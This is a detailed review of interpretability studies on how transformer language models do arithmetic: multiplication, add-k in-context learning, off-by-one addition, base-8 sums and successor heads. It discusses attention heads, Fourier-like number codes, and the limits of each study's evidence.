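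A transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, trained only on problems and answers, got about 81% of the digits right but at most about 1% of the complete answers. A 12-layer model did no better. Both learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time, the middle digits of the two-layer model's answer were unaffected by some of the digits they should depend on.

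Either of two changes to the training solved the problem for the same small architecture. The first was implicit chain-of-thought, in which the training examples start with the written working included and lose eight tokens of it in each pass through the data, until only the problem and answer remain. This model reached 100% accuracy. The second used no written working but added a training objective that required two attention heads to predict tₖ at each step, and this model reached 99%. A two-layer transformer can therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training does not produce it.

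In the model trained with implicit chain-of-thought, each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair at the current position. When the model later writes a digit of the answer, second-layer heads read those positions to collect information about the pairs that digit depends on. For the hundreds digit, for example, they read the position of b₂, where the first layer has stored information about the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂). This account comes from attention patterns and probes. The success of the extra objective is better evidence that the running total had been missing.

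This model also encodes digits with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Six terms (a constant and five waves) explained a median of 99% of the variation across the ten digits in the final layer and 84% in the embeddings. The same six terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random values, so these figures are less striking than they look.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line rather than from multiplication itself. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Language models do receive numbers in a line, however, so the difficulty that Bai and colleagues found still applies to them.

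### Multiplication errors that preserve parity

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested whether the noise model also predicts errors in long multiplication, which ends with an addition. The test used 16,991 problems and several open models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting version of the noise model had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would.

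One reason may be that carries in multiplication are much larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 and a carry of 8, which total 170, so Φ for the next column is 17. When adding three numbers, Φ always stays below 3. The noise model also assumes that the column sum is right and only the carry is uncertain, but in multiplication the language model can get the products wrong too.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, as in addition. A separate code for parity, like the period-2 feature in the number helix, could explain the errors in the tens, because the model could get the digit wrong but its parity right. But Bolton and colleagues did not examine or alter any activations. The parity pattern was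 weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68–70%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Those last two models were also much less accurate, so their errors may be closer to guesses.

### Intermediate results in 2 + 3 × 4

To evaluate 2 + 3 × 4 in a single pass, a model could first compute 12 and then add 2. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for such intermediate results in Llama-3.2-3B. They used expressions with three one-digit numbers and two operations, with and without brackets, and kept the 4,401 of 8,547 that the model answered correctly. In 63.6% of these, early decoding showed the intermediate result as the top token at some point between layers 16 and 27. It always became the top token just after an MLP layer.

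A linear probe could predict the intermediate result much earlier, from the first layers. This is weaker evidence that the model has computed the result, because a weighted sum of two random digits from 1 to 9 explains 88% of the variation in their product.

The model also has to perform the operations in the right order. After the first attention layer, a probe on the operator's vector predicted which operation comes first with 100% accuracy. In these expressions, though, the type of operator, its position and the brackets largely settle the order, so the probe may have detected only the layout. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues therefore exchanged selected entries between the vectors for "+" and "*" in "3 + 4 * 5 =", looking for the smallest set that would make the model answer 35, which is (3 + 4) × 5. Such exchanges worked in several examples. They did not simply swap the two operators, which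 would have given 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. But the researchers chose the entries for their effect on the wrong answer and did not report how often the method works. They also did not replace the intermediate result itself to see whether the final answer changes to match, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the number that early decoding reveals.

### Different heads for different lengths

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, asked whether Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters adds four-digit and eight-digit numbers by the same method, as a person does. They studied 64 kinds of sum, one for each pairing of lengths from one to eight digits, and used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered for each kind.

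The results fell into three groups: sums of two numbers of equal length, sums in which one number has a single digit, and all other sums. The important heads were similar within each group but differed between groups. For numbers of equal length, most of these heads were in layers 14 to 17 of 26, while sums with a one-digit number also relied on earlier layers. The model was more accurate when the longer number came first, and for sums with a one-digit number it used partly different heads depending on which number was longer.

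Sun and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the heads change, but not their broader conclusion that the model switches between algorithms. They did not patch the MLP layers, which do much of the adding in other models. Gemma-2 also processes numbers digit by digit, so a change of length moves every later digit to a new position, and different heads may have to bring the same information to the same calculation. The result still complicates comparisons between addition and other tasks, because a difference in heads could come from the length of the numbers rather than the task.

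*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extended the comparison to the more than 79,000 connections in the same model, ranking them by importance for each kind of sum. Accuracy fluctuated more where the ranking changed more from one kind of sum to another. This is a correlation, and longer numbers could affect both the ranking and the accuracy.

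## Inferring an added constant from examples

The arrow prompt, "2→5, 7→10, 4→", is an example of the add-k task. In this task, the prompt gives several pairs x→x+k for a fixed whole number k, followed by a new x, and the model must answer x+k.

The most detailed study of this task is *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt had five examples, with the input x from 1 to 100 and the added constant k from 1 to 30. The main model was Llama-3-8B-instruct, a version of Llama-3 tuned to follow instructions, which answered 87% of these prompts correctly.

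In many few-shot tasks, a model can guess the task from the query alone. After "iPhone 5→", for example, a company name is a likely answer. When the task is to add k, the query "4→" is compatible with every k. Copying an earlier answer rarely works either. Because k is the same throughout a prompt, an example has the right answer only if its input equals the query, which happens in about 5% of prompts when five inputs are drawn at random from 100 numbers. The 30 versions of the task also share the same format and range of inputs, so averaging a head's output over all values of k removes the information about k and leaves everything else. Researchers can then study the rule separately from the formatting.

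### From 1,024 heads to three

Hu and colleagues looked for the heads that carry k to the last arrow. For each head h and each k, they averaged the head's output at the last arrow over 100 prompts with five examples, which gives a vector hₖ. They then took prompts with no examples, such as "4→", and added a weighted sum of these vectors to the residual stream at the arrow, about a third of the way through the network:

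vₖ = Σ cₕ hₖ

The sum runs over all 1,024 heads, and each weight cₕ lies between 0 and 1. This is a function vector with adjustable weights. To find the weights, they minimised

L(c) = average of ℓ(x, x + k; vₖ) + 0.05 × Σ cₕ

where the average is over values of x and k. The loss ℓ is low when the model, given x and the vector, puts a high probability on x + k. The other term penalises every head in proportion to its weight, so a head that contributes little ends up with a weight near zero.

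The weights were fitted on 25 values of k, and five more were kept for testing. On those five, the vector gave 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for real examples, so the chosen heads carry k in general, not just the values used in the fit. Only 33 heads had weights above 0.2, and the other 991 had weights below 0.01.

Adding up the outputs of the 33 heads, without weighting them, gave 85%. The 33 heads that scored highest under the method of Todd and colleagues gave only 31%, and 13 heads were in both sets. That method scores each head alone, while the optimisation selects heads for how well they work together. The comparison also favours the optimisation, which maximises almost the same quantity that is being measured.

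Some of the 33 heads might signal only that the answer should be a number. To find the ones that carry k, Hu and colleagues replaced hₖ with its average over all k in different groups of heads. Accuracy was still 83% when only the heads in layers 13 and 15 kept their information about k, and 79% when only three of those heads did, one in layer 13 and two in layer 15. The strongest head alone gave 21%, but 85% when its output was multiplied by six. So one head contains nearly all the information about k, but its normal output is too weak to determine the answer.

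On normal prompts with five examples, averaging the outputs of the three heads over k lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three other heads from the 33 left accuracy at 86% or more in 95% of cases. The three heads clearly matter, but other components must also carry k, or take over when these heads fail. Otherwise the model would have to guess among 30 values and would be right about 3% of the time.

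### Six dimensions for k

Each of the three heads has 30 vectors hₖ, one for each k. Hu and colleagues found that six directions account for 97% of the variation among a head's vectors. When they kept only those six directions in each head, accuracy fell from 79% to 76%.

In the strongest head, the six dimensions can be rotated and stretched so that each follows a wave in the added constant k. The waves have periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50, and the two with period 10 have different phases. These are Fourier features like those in the representations of ordinary numbers. The four waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 should give the last digit of k, and the two with periods 25 and 50 should give its rough size.

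The last-digit dimensions are the same for k = 13 as for k = 3 or 23. If a head's vector keeps only these dimensions, the model should complete "4→" with a number that ends in 7, but it may give 7 or 27 instead of 17. The results roughly matched this prediction. With only the last-digit dimensions of the strongest head kept, the last digit was usually right even when the whole answer was wrong. When those dimensions were removed instead, almost all the wrong answers had a wrong last digit. Removing only the parity dimension did little harm, perhaps because the waves of period 10 also determine whether k is odd.

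The evidence that the slow dimensions are periodic is much weaker. Since k stops at 30, a wave of period 50 never completes a cycle, and one of period 25 barely does. Any smooth code for the size of k could look the same over this range.

### Reading y − x from each example

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so researchers can split it exactly into the contributions of individual tokens. For a prompt p,

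W h(p) = Σ αₜ W O V zₜ

where zₜ is the residual stream at token t as it enters the head, V and O are the head's value and output maps, αₜ is the attention from the last arrow to token t, and W projects the result onto the head's six dimensions for k. The part W O V zₜ is what the head would take from token t, and αₜ is how much of it the head uses.

Both were largest at the answer tokens of the examples, which are 5 and 10 in "2→5, 7→10, 4→". These heads attend to the same places an induction head would, but they pass on the difference between each answer and its input instead of the answer token itself.

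To test whether each example contributes its own difference, Hu and colleagues used prompts whose examples disagree about k. In "2→5, 7→12, 10→19, 4→", the differences are 3, 5 and 9, so the signal from the 5 should resemble h₃ most, the signal from the 12 should resemble h₅, and the signal from the 19 should resemble h₉. The head would then write a blend of the three, weighted by attention. In a randomly chosen prompt with five conflicting examples, the signal from each answer token did match its own example's difference best in all three heads, though one prompt isn't enough to establish how reliable the pattern is.

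The result also implies that the subtraction happens before these heads act. The code for the difference contains terms such as

cos(2π(y − x)/T) = cos(2πy/T) cos(2πx/T) + sin(2πy/T) sin(2πx/T)

which multiply a value that depends on y by one that depends on x. The maps V and O are linear, so they can't produce such products from separate codes for x and y. Something in the earlier layers must already have combined the two numbers at the answer token. Hu and colleagues' decomposition begins at that token and leaves open which components do the subtracting. Extracting the rule is therefore partly an arithmetic task itself.

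### Do later examples correct earlier ones?

Hu and colleagues also report a "self-correction mechanism", in which later examples cancel errors in the signal from earlier ones. They measured how strongly the residual stream at each of the five answer tokens pointed along hₖ for the correct k. They then correlated each pair of these measurements over 100 prompts, which gave ten correlations for each k. In the strongest head, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27.

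This is a large effect. With 100 prompts, chance alone would give sums of about −0.4 and 0.4. If the five signals are scaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of their total is

5 + 2 × (sum of the ten correlations) = 5 + 2 × (−1.74) = 1.52

whereas five independent signals would give 5. When one example's signal is weak, the others tend to make up for it, and the total varies much less than it otherwise would. The other head in layer 15 showed the same pattern, and the head in layer 13 a weaker one, with sums of −0.76 and 0.28.

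The correlations do suggest that the examples interact. The inputs are random and no position can attend to later ones, so the signals should be nearly independent unless the later signals depend on earlier examples. But this dependence could arise without the model detecting or correcting a mistake. The measurement records how much of the right signal is present, so a low value could mean either that the signal is for the wrong k or that it is weak. It could be weak because the model adds less information about k once earlier examples have made it clear, or because heads in earlier layers attend more to previous examples and therefore less to the current example's own input.

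The results from prompts with conflicting examples are also some evidence against strong correction. In those prompts, each later example still signalled its own difference most strongly, although this could have masked a smaller opposing signal.

Wang and colleagues use a control that would help explain the negative correlations. They block attention between examples while letting the last position attend to all of them. If the correlations remained, they could not come from examples responding to each other. Testing for correction itself would take a further experiment, such as changing one example's signal to k + 1 and checking whether the signals from later examples shift towards k − 1.

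Wang and colleagues' results give the idea only limited support. They found that passing information between examples helps mainly by redirecting attention. The self-correction that Hu and colleagues describe would have to appear in the values, and when Wang and colleagues isolated the effect on the values, the changes helped in some cases and hurt in others. These were word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, so add-k may behave differently.

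### Other models

Hu and colleagues repeated the search in two smaller Llama models and in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In each they found three heads in a single layer:

| Model | Accuracy with five examples | Accuracy with no examples and the three heads' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 87% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 29% |

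The 3-billion-parameter models did better with the vectors than with real examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest head's vector, multiplied by five, raised accuracy to 95%. The vector is an average over 100 prompts, so it is less noisy than the signal the model gets from a single prompt. The model can evidently add k to a number once it has a strong, clean signal for k, so most of its errors on normal prompts probably come from inferring k from the examples.

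The account fits Qwen poorly. Even a weighted sum over all heads reached only 61%. One of the three heads has the same periodic code as the Llama heads, but the behaviour of the other two changes between the ranges k = 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. The signals at the answer tokens still roughly match y − x, but they are sometimes off by 10 or 20. Hu and colleagues suspect the tokeniser is the cause, because Qwen's splits numbers into single digits and Llama's does not. The negative correlations were clear only in the periodic head. In one of the others, the negative correlations summed to −0.37 and the positive ones to 2.62.

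A model can do this task without a periodic code. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained only on add-k with up to 16 values of k. Probes could identify k in the output of the second layer's attention, and the answer appeared in the MLP that follows. The average attention outputs for different k lay in order of k along a nearly straight line, which accounted for more than 99.9% of their variation. Blending the vectors for the smallest and largest k made the network add a value in between, so position along the line controls the answer.

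Much as in Llama, attention supplies k before an MLP adds it. The two networks may encode k differently because of their training. A network trained only on this task can use any code that works, while Llama already has a periodic code for numbers that it uses in ordinary sums, which would favour reusing it here. The networks differ in many other ways, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

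### Worked examples when the operation is visible

Examples also help when there is no rule to infer. In "1+3+4=8. 6+6+3=", the plus signs already specify the operation, but the solved sum still makes a correct answer more likely. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) studied why this happens in four open models with 6.7 to 12 billion parameters. Their problems had three operands and used addition, subtraction or multiplication. In Pythia-12B, one example raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%, and further examples did not help.

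They then kept only the problems that a model solved with the example and failed without it, and altered the example. Pythia-12B gave these results:

| Change to "1+3+4=8" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Operands replaced by unrelated words or symbols | 69.4% |
| Wrong result: "15" | 37.4% |
| Right result in the wrong format: "eight" | 30.6% |
| Wrong result in the wrong format: "fifteen" | 29.2% |
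| Result replaced by a random symbol, such as "x" | 0% |

Polyakov and colleagues conclude that consistent formatting matters more than correctness. The accuracies alone support this only weakly, since 30.6% and 37.4% are not far apart. When the example gave its result in words, the model often answered in words too, so some of the errors may be correct sums in the wrong format. Their choice of problems also exaggerates every drop, because a model that succeeds with one example partly by luck will sometimes fail with an equally good one. A useful baseline would be the accuracy with a different correct example.

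Activation patching shows a larger difference. Polyakov and colleagues copied the output of the first MLP layer at the example's result into a run without the example, and measured how far this moved the logits towards the correct answer. The effect was 3.16 with the original example, 2.53 with a wrong result and 1.53 with a right result in the wrong format. Format also mattered more than correctness in the same test on MPT-7B.

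A single vector could replace much of the example's effect. Polyakov and colleagues built function vectors from prompts that mixed the different operations, and added them to problems without examples. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

| Model and format | No example | Vector | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, digits | 48.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Pythia-12B, words | 25.7% | 44.3% | 50.0% |
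| Llama-3.1-8B, digits | 30.0% | 55.0% | 76.7% |

Each vector is an average over several operations, so it is unlikely to specify any one of them, and Polyakov and colleagues infer that it mainly carries the output format. It could also carry anything else the prompts have in common, such as an indication that a finished result should come next. In Llama, which was tested on harder problems with numbers up to 999, the vector recovered only about half of the benefit, so a real example must supply something the average lacks.

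They also used early decoding to look for partial sums in the example, such as 1 + 3, and found them only in late layers at the example's "=". By then the middle layers had already passed information from the example to the new problem, so these late-layer sums could not have been part of that information. But early decoding can miss a number in a periodic code, so the sums may have been present earlier in another form.

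This helps to explain why Hu and colleagues needed 33 heads at first but only three to carry k. In add-k, the examples supply both a format and a number. The other 30 heads could work with outputs averaged over k. Those averages can't specify a rule, but they can indicate what kind of answer to give. When the plus signs are visible, an example may add mostly that general information.

### Does the model then add as usual?

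In the add-k injection experiments, the model can produce 7 when given only "4→" and the vector for k = 3, which doesn't contain the answer. The model therefore first infers k and encodes it at the last arrow, and later components add it to the query.

The idea that those components also answer "3+4=" is still an inference, based mainly on the similarity of the codes. The heads found by Hu and colleagues represent k with periods 2, 5 and 10, which models also use to represent the operands of ordinary sums. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of the 448 heads account for more than 80% of attention's effect on addition, and that helices for a, b and a + b describe the heads' outputs well. A head that writes a code for k could plausibly fill the same role as one that writes a code for b.

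The layers match too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the interval in "six months after August" reaches the last position at layer 15, and the shared addition neurons act on it at layer 18. Two of the three add-k heads in Llama-3-8B-instruct are also in layer 15, so k would arrive in time for an MLP at layer 18 to use it. But this compares two different versions of the model, and the timing would also fit if a separate set of neurons in the same layers used k.

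Feucht and colleagues did not run their patching tests of reuse on add-k. If add-k uses the same mechanism, disabling their 28 neurons should impair add-k about as much as ordinary addition. Replacing the code for 9 in "9+4=" with the code for k = 3 from an arrow prompt should also make the model answer 7. The subtraction at each answer token needs a similar test, since it might use the same components the model uses to answer "5−2=" or others the model learned for comparing examples.

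## Altering a known operation: off-by-one addition

In the arrow prompt, "4→" has no usual answer to compete with the rule in the examples, but "3+3=" has one. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model answers 6 if it sticks to ordinary arithmetic and 7 if it follows the examples. To get 7, it has to do an addition it already knows and then apply a change it can learn only from the prompt.

Ye and colleagues (presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) call this task off-by-one addition. They tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-2, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Phi-4) on it, using numbers up to 999. All six learned the altered rule to some extent, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

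Larger offsets were generally harder. Gemma-2 did well with offsets of 10 and −10, perhaps because it reads numbers digit by digit and the units digit stays the same. It also tended to do better with even offsets than odd ones. This might be because it encodes parity separately and an even offset leaves the sum's parity unchanged, but nobody has tested that here.

### The circuit in Gemma-2

Ye and colleagues looked for the circuit in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, which has 42 layers with 16 heads each. Working backwards from the logits with path patching, they found 18 heads in three groups. They propose that the computation runs as follows:

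1. The earlier layers draft the ordinary sum. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model expects 2.
2. The next token turns out to be 3. At that position, eight previous-token heads in layers 29 to 38 attend to the "=" just before it and register the mismatch.
3. At the last "=", six function induction heads in layers 25 to 39 attend to the answers in the examples, retrieve the mismatch and write "+1".
4. Four consolidation heads in the last two layers, which attend mainly to the current token, settle the final answer.

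Early decoding supports the order of these steps. The logits of 6 and 7 develop similarly on ordinary and altered prompts until about layer 25 and then diverge. After layer 38, the lead of 6 over 7 drops sharply, but only on altered prompts. This fits the patching results, in which one head in layer 39 accounted for 27% of the gap.

The evidence for the previous-token heads is mixed. Ablating them almost completely restores ordinary addition, so off-by-one addition depends on them. But when Ye and colleagues added these heads' outputs to an unrelated prompt, both x+1 and x−1 became more likely, although the hypothesis predicts only x+1. They attribute this to the change of task and the averaging in their method. In addition, one of the function induction heads is in layer 25, before every previous-token head on the list, so it must get its information about the examples from somewhere else.

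The circuit is also incomplete in other ways. A search for missing heads found six that raise its faithfulness from 78.4% to 89%, and two of them fit none of the three groups. Patching also showed that MLP layers matter at some positions, but Ye and colleagues traced only the attention heads. To save computation, they searched for the circuit using four examples per prompt, where Gemma-2 gets only 33% of the answers right. They ran the later tests with 16 examples, where it gets 86% right.

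### Side by side with the induction circuit

The circuit resembles the one that continues "lamp frog seven lamp" with "frog":

| Stage | Induction, "lamp frog seven lamp" | Function induction, "1+1=3, 4+4=" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | At "frog", attends to "lamp" and copies its identity | At the answer 3, attends to "=", where the model expected 2 |
| Later head | At the second "lamp", attends to "frog" | At the last "=", attends to the answer 3 |
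| What it passes on | The token "frog" | The change, "+1" |
| Result | "frog" becomes more likely | The drafted 8 becomes 9 |

The two circuits may connect their heads differently. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head affects the later head's key, which determines where that head attends. In the off-by-one circuit, Ye and colleagues traced the previous-token heads' influence to the function induction heads' values, which determine what those heads pass on. The previous-token heads might also affect the keys, but this experiment could not have detected that, because "=" comes before every answer in both the ordinary and the altered prompts.

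The results support a similar algorithm. They don't show that the same heads perform both tasks, because Ye and colleagues did not report how the six heads behave on repeated random tokens. Some ordinary copying may also contribute, since Gemma-2 and Mistral were more accurate when the right answer had already appeared among the examples.

### Nine pieces of "+1"

The function induction heads are the six heads described earlier, whose ablation lowered accuracy on the altered sums to 0%. Ye and colleagues found that without them the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so these heads seem to produce the off-by-one change and do little of the addition itself.

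To see what each head contributes, they added its output to prompts that call for simple repetition, such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. They included three further heads whose effects had been too weak for the original list. Together the nine heads promoted 4, and more generally x+1 for an input x. None of them did this alone. In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues summarise the effects, which for x = 3 amount to this:

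- one head suppresses 3 and promotes 2 and 4;
- one promotes 4 and 5;
- one promotes every digit above 3;
- one suppresses every digit below 3;
- the other five suppress 3, 2 or both.

If we count each promotion as +1 and each suppression as −1, the totals are 3 for the digit 4, 2 for 5, 1 for each higher digit, and −5 for 3. The real effects differ in size, but this rough count shows how imprecise components can together produce an exact rule. The heuristic neurons described earlier combine in much the same way.

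A fixed vector that affected the logits directly would promote the same digits for every x, so some later component presumably combines the heads' output with x. Ye and colleagues suspect that the attention and MLP layers after the heads do this.

The heads' output also depends on the offset in the examples. When the offset is 2 or −2, the head in layer 25 has a stronger effect and promotes the shifted answer. When it is 1 or −1, that head helps mainly by suppressing x. Some of the other heads suppress x for every offset. Most of the nine are also active in ordinary addition, where together they promote x and suppress x−1.

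Repeating the ablation in Llama-3, Mistral and Llama-2 gave the same pattern: without their function induction heads, the models went back to ordinary sums.

### Later than the function vector heads

A function induction head fits the general description of a function vector head, because its output makes a model perform a task on a prompt without examples. Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of head in Llama-2 7B, for which Todd and colleagues had published scores. The ten strongest function vector heads are in layers 9 to 16 and the six function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, so no head is in both groups.

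Llama-2 is a poor model for this comparison, though. It gets only 6% of single-digit off-by-one sums right, and the combined effect of its function induction heads is closer to "+2" than to "+1". The function vector scores also come from other tasks. A fairer test would compute these scores on off-by-one prompts, in a model that can do the task.

Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads are a kind of function vector head that acts only in multi-step tasks, and acts late because the earlier steps have to finish first. There may be other kinds. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that represent the task and are also largely distinct from the function vector heads.

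The add-k heads also act earlier than the function induction heads. They are in layers 13 and 15 of Llama-3-8B-instruct, while the function induction heads are in layers 23 and 26 of Llama-3 8B. Feucht and colleagues found the addition between these, at layer 18 of Llama-3.1. This order fits the explanation, because the "+1" applies to a finished sum, although the layers come from three versions of the model.

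### Heads that work against the examples

The consolidation heads are so named because they come last and seem to weigh the two candidate answers. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to the repetition prompts, three of the four heads suppressed answers other than x and one promoted them. Together, the heads promoted x and suppressed x+1, the opposite of what the function induction heads do. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the heads' role and the reason they emerge are unclear.

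Other tasks have heads like this. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts gave pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7. Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Setting the suppressing heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. One group of heads that hurt accuracy on the digit rules supported correct answers on antonyms, so these heads were not simply defective. A similar test, which would be easy to run, could show whether Gemma-2 does better at off-by-one addition without its consolidation heads.

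Ye and colleagues' study grew partly out of earlier work on misleading examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with wrong answers. In the early layers, the models behaved much as they did with correct examples, but after a critical layer their accuracy fell progressively. Heads in late layers that copied false information from the examples seemed to be part of the cause, and ablating them reduced the decline.

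In off-by-one addition, the usual answer also comes first and the altered one later. But "+1" can't be copied from an earlier answer as a wrong label can. The model also uses its function induction heads in legitimate tasks, so Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

### The same heads in other tasks

They tested this with four pairs of tasks, each consisting of a familiar task and an altered version:

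- sums, and sums that are off by another number, such as 2;
- multiple-choice exam questions, and the same questions with every answer moved on by one letter, so that B becomes C;
- copying a letter, and replacing it with the one two places later in the alphabet (a Caesar cipher);
- two-digit addition in base 10, and the same in base 8.

In every pair, replacing the six heads' outputs with those from the familiar task made the model worse at the altered version and more likely to give the familiar answer. Accuracy on the altered version fell to 12% for the shifted exam questions and 36% for the cipher. Replacing the three weaker heads' outputs as well reduced accuracy to about zero on both. Ye and colleagues suggest that those three heads may specialise in letters.

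This is reuse in a fairly strong sense, since heads found with single-digit sums are also necessary for answering exam questions under a shifted key. But all four alterations involve moving along an ordered list, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism handles other kinds of function. Even among shifts, Gemma-2 could manage the cipher only for −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. A shift of 13 is the widely used ROT13 code, which the model may already have learned from its training data.

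Training a small model on both versions of a task doesn't readily produce this ability. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on sums preceded by five examples, with half the prompts using ordinary addition and half using off-by-one addition. The models got roughly half of each kind right, so they had not learned to tell from the examples which rule applied. When the training mixture was ordinary and off-by-two addition, the models mostly answered off by one, apparently averaging the two rules. They scored 76% on off-by-one prompts, which they had never seen, and 16% or less on each of the two kinds they had trained on.

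### Base 8: when to add 2

Researchers use arithmetic in unfamiliar bases to distinguish a general skill from memorised answers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) names the base in the prompt and checks that the model has understood it by asking which number comes after a given one. In Ye and colleagues' test, the prompt never mentions base 8, so the model has to work out the rule from 32 solved sums.

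Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, and a column carries when it reaches 8 instead of 10. For two-digit sums with two-digit answers, there is a shortcut that starts from the ordinary sum:

- if the units digits add up to 7 or less, leave the ordinary sum as it is;
- if they add up to 8 or more, add 2 to it.

For example, 13 + 35 is ordinarily 48, and in base 8 the answer is written 50. The model's function induction heads can already supply "+2". What it has to learn from the examples is the condition. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2 on 100 prompts of each of three kinds:

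| Units digits add up to | Example | Ordinary sum | Base-8 answer | Ordinary sum left unchanged | Correct adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93% | none needed |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68% | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83% | 14% |

When the units add up to 8 or 9, both digits have to change, but in 16% of these cases the model changed only the tens digit. In 7% of the cases where no change was needed, it changed a digit anyway. With the function induction heads ablated, the model gave the ordinary sum on all 300 prompts, so both the correct and the mistaken adjustments depend on those heads.

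The model mostly fails to learn when to add 2. If the units digits are random, 36 of the 64 possible pairs add up to 7 or less, so never adding 2 would give the right answer 56% of the time. The rates in the table give an overall accuracy of about 59%. Nearly all of that comes from sums that are the same in base 8 and base 10, so it does not show partial mastery of base 8.

A mechanism that blends the examples would produce errors like these, but it would not explain why the model adjusts more often where it should. In a prompt of random sums, a little over half the examples show no change and the rest show "+2", so the average is a weak "+2". Blending alone would produce about the same rate of adjustment in all three rows, so the model may also have weakly learned the condition. Ye and colleagues suggest that inferring the condition is an extra step, and that Gemma-2 may be unable to infer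 two unfamiliar steps at once.

### Successor heads

Language models also have heads that add one without any examples. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues describe attention heads that turn "3" into "4", "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". To find them, they pass a single token t through a short path in the network:

scores(t) = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E(t))

Here W_E is the embedding, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV maps a head's input to its output, and W_U converts the result to logits. If t is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Gould and colleagues ran this test on numbers, number words, days, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

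The heads rely on a shared code for position in a sequence. In Pythia-1.4B, the output of the first MLP layer contains features for the last digit of a number, so 2, 32 and 172 share a feature. A probe trained only on numerals also recovered the last digit of a token's position for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. Replacing the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the one for 7 makes the successor head promote "eighth". Edits that substitute a lower number work less well because the head is biased towards larger numbers in general, which the last-digit features don't explain.

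On ordinary text, succession accounted for only about 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The head also helps complete acronyms. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies a head in GPT-2 that passes a successor test for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97, compared with an average of 3% across all heads.

A successor head's weights contain the "+1", so it promotes "4" whenever its input is "3". A function induction head writes "+1" only when the examples show it, and writes another change if they show that instead. The two kinds of head could still work together if function induction heads signal that one should be added and a successor head adds it. But successor heads act on tokens, and in "3+3=" the 6 never appears as a token, so the model would have to represent its intermediate 6 in a form that a successor head can use.

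Ye and colleagues did not test whether function induction heads overlap with successor heads, and Gould and colleagues did not study off-by-one addition. Both groups examined Llama-2 7B, so a simple first test would be to compute successor scores for the function induction heads in that model. A model that does off-by-one addition well would be more informative.

Comparing attention patterns would not be enough to show which heads a task depends on. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three models with about 1 billion active parameters on sequences of days, months and numbers. Xu picked the five heads in each model that best matched the pattern expected of successor heads, which is strong attention to the current token. In OLMoE, ablating these heads lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, while ablating the previous-token heads lowered it by 57.6.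 In OLMo, ablating the five heads lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but all five were in the first layer, where ablating five random heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

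## Algebra with symbols whose meaning is set by the prompt

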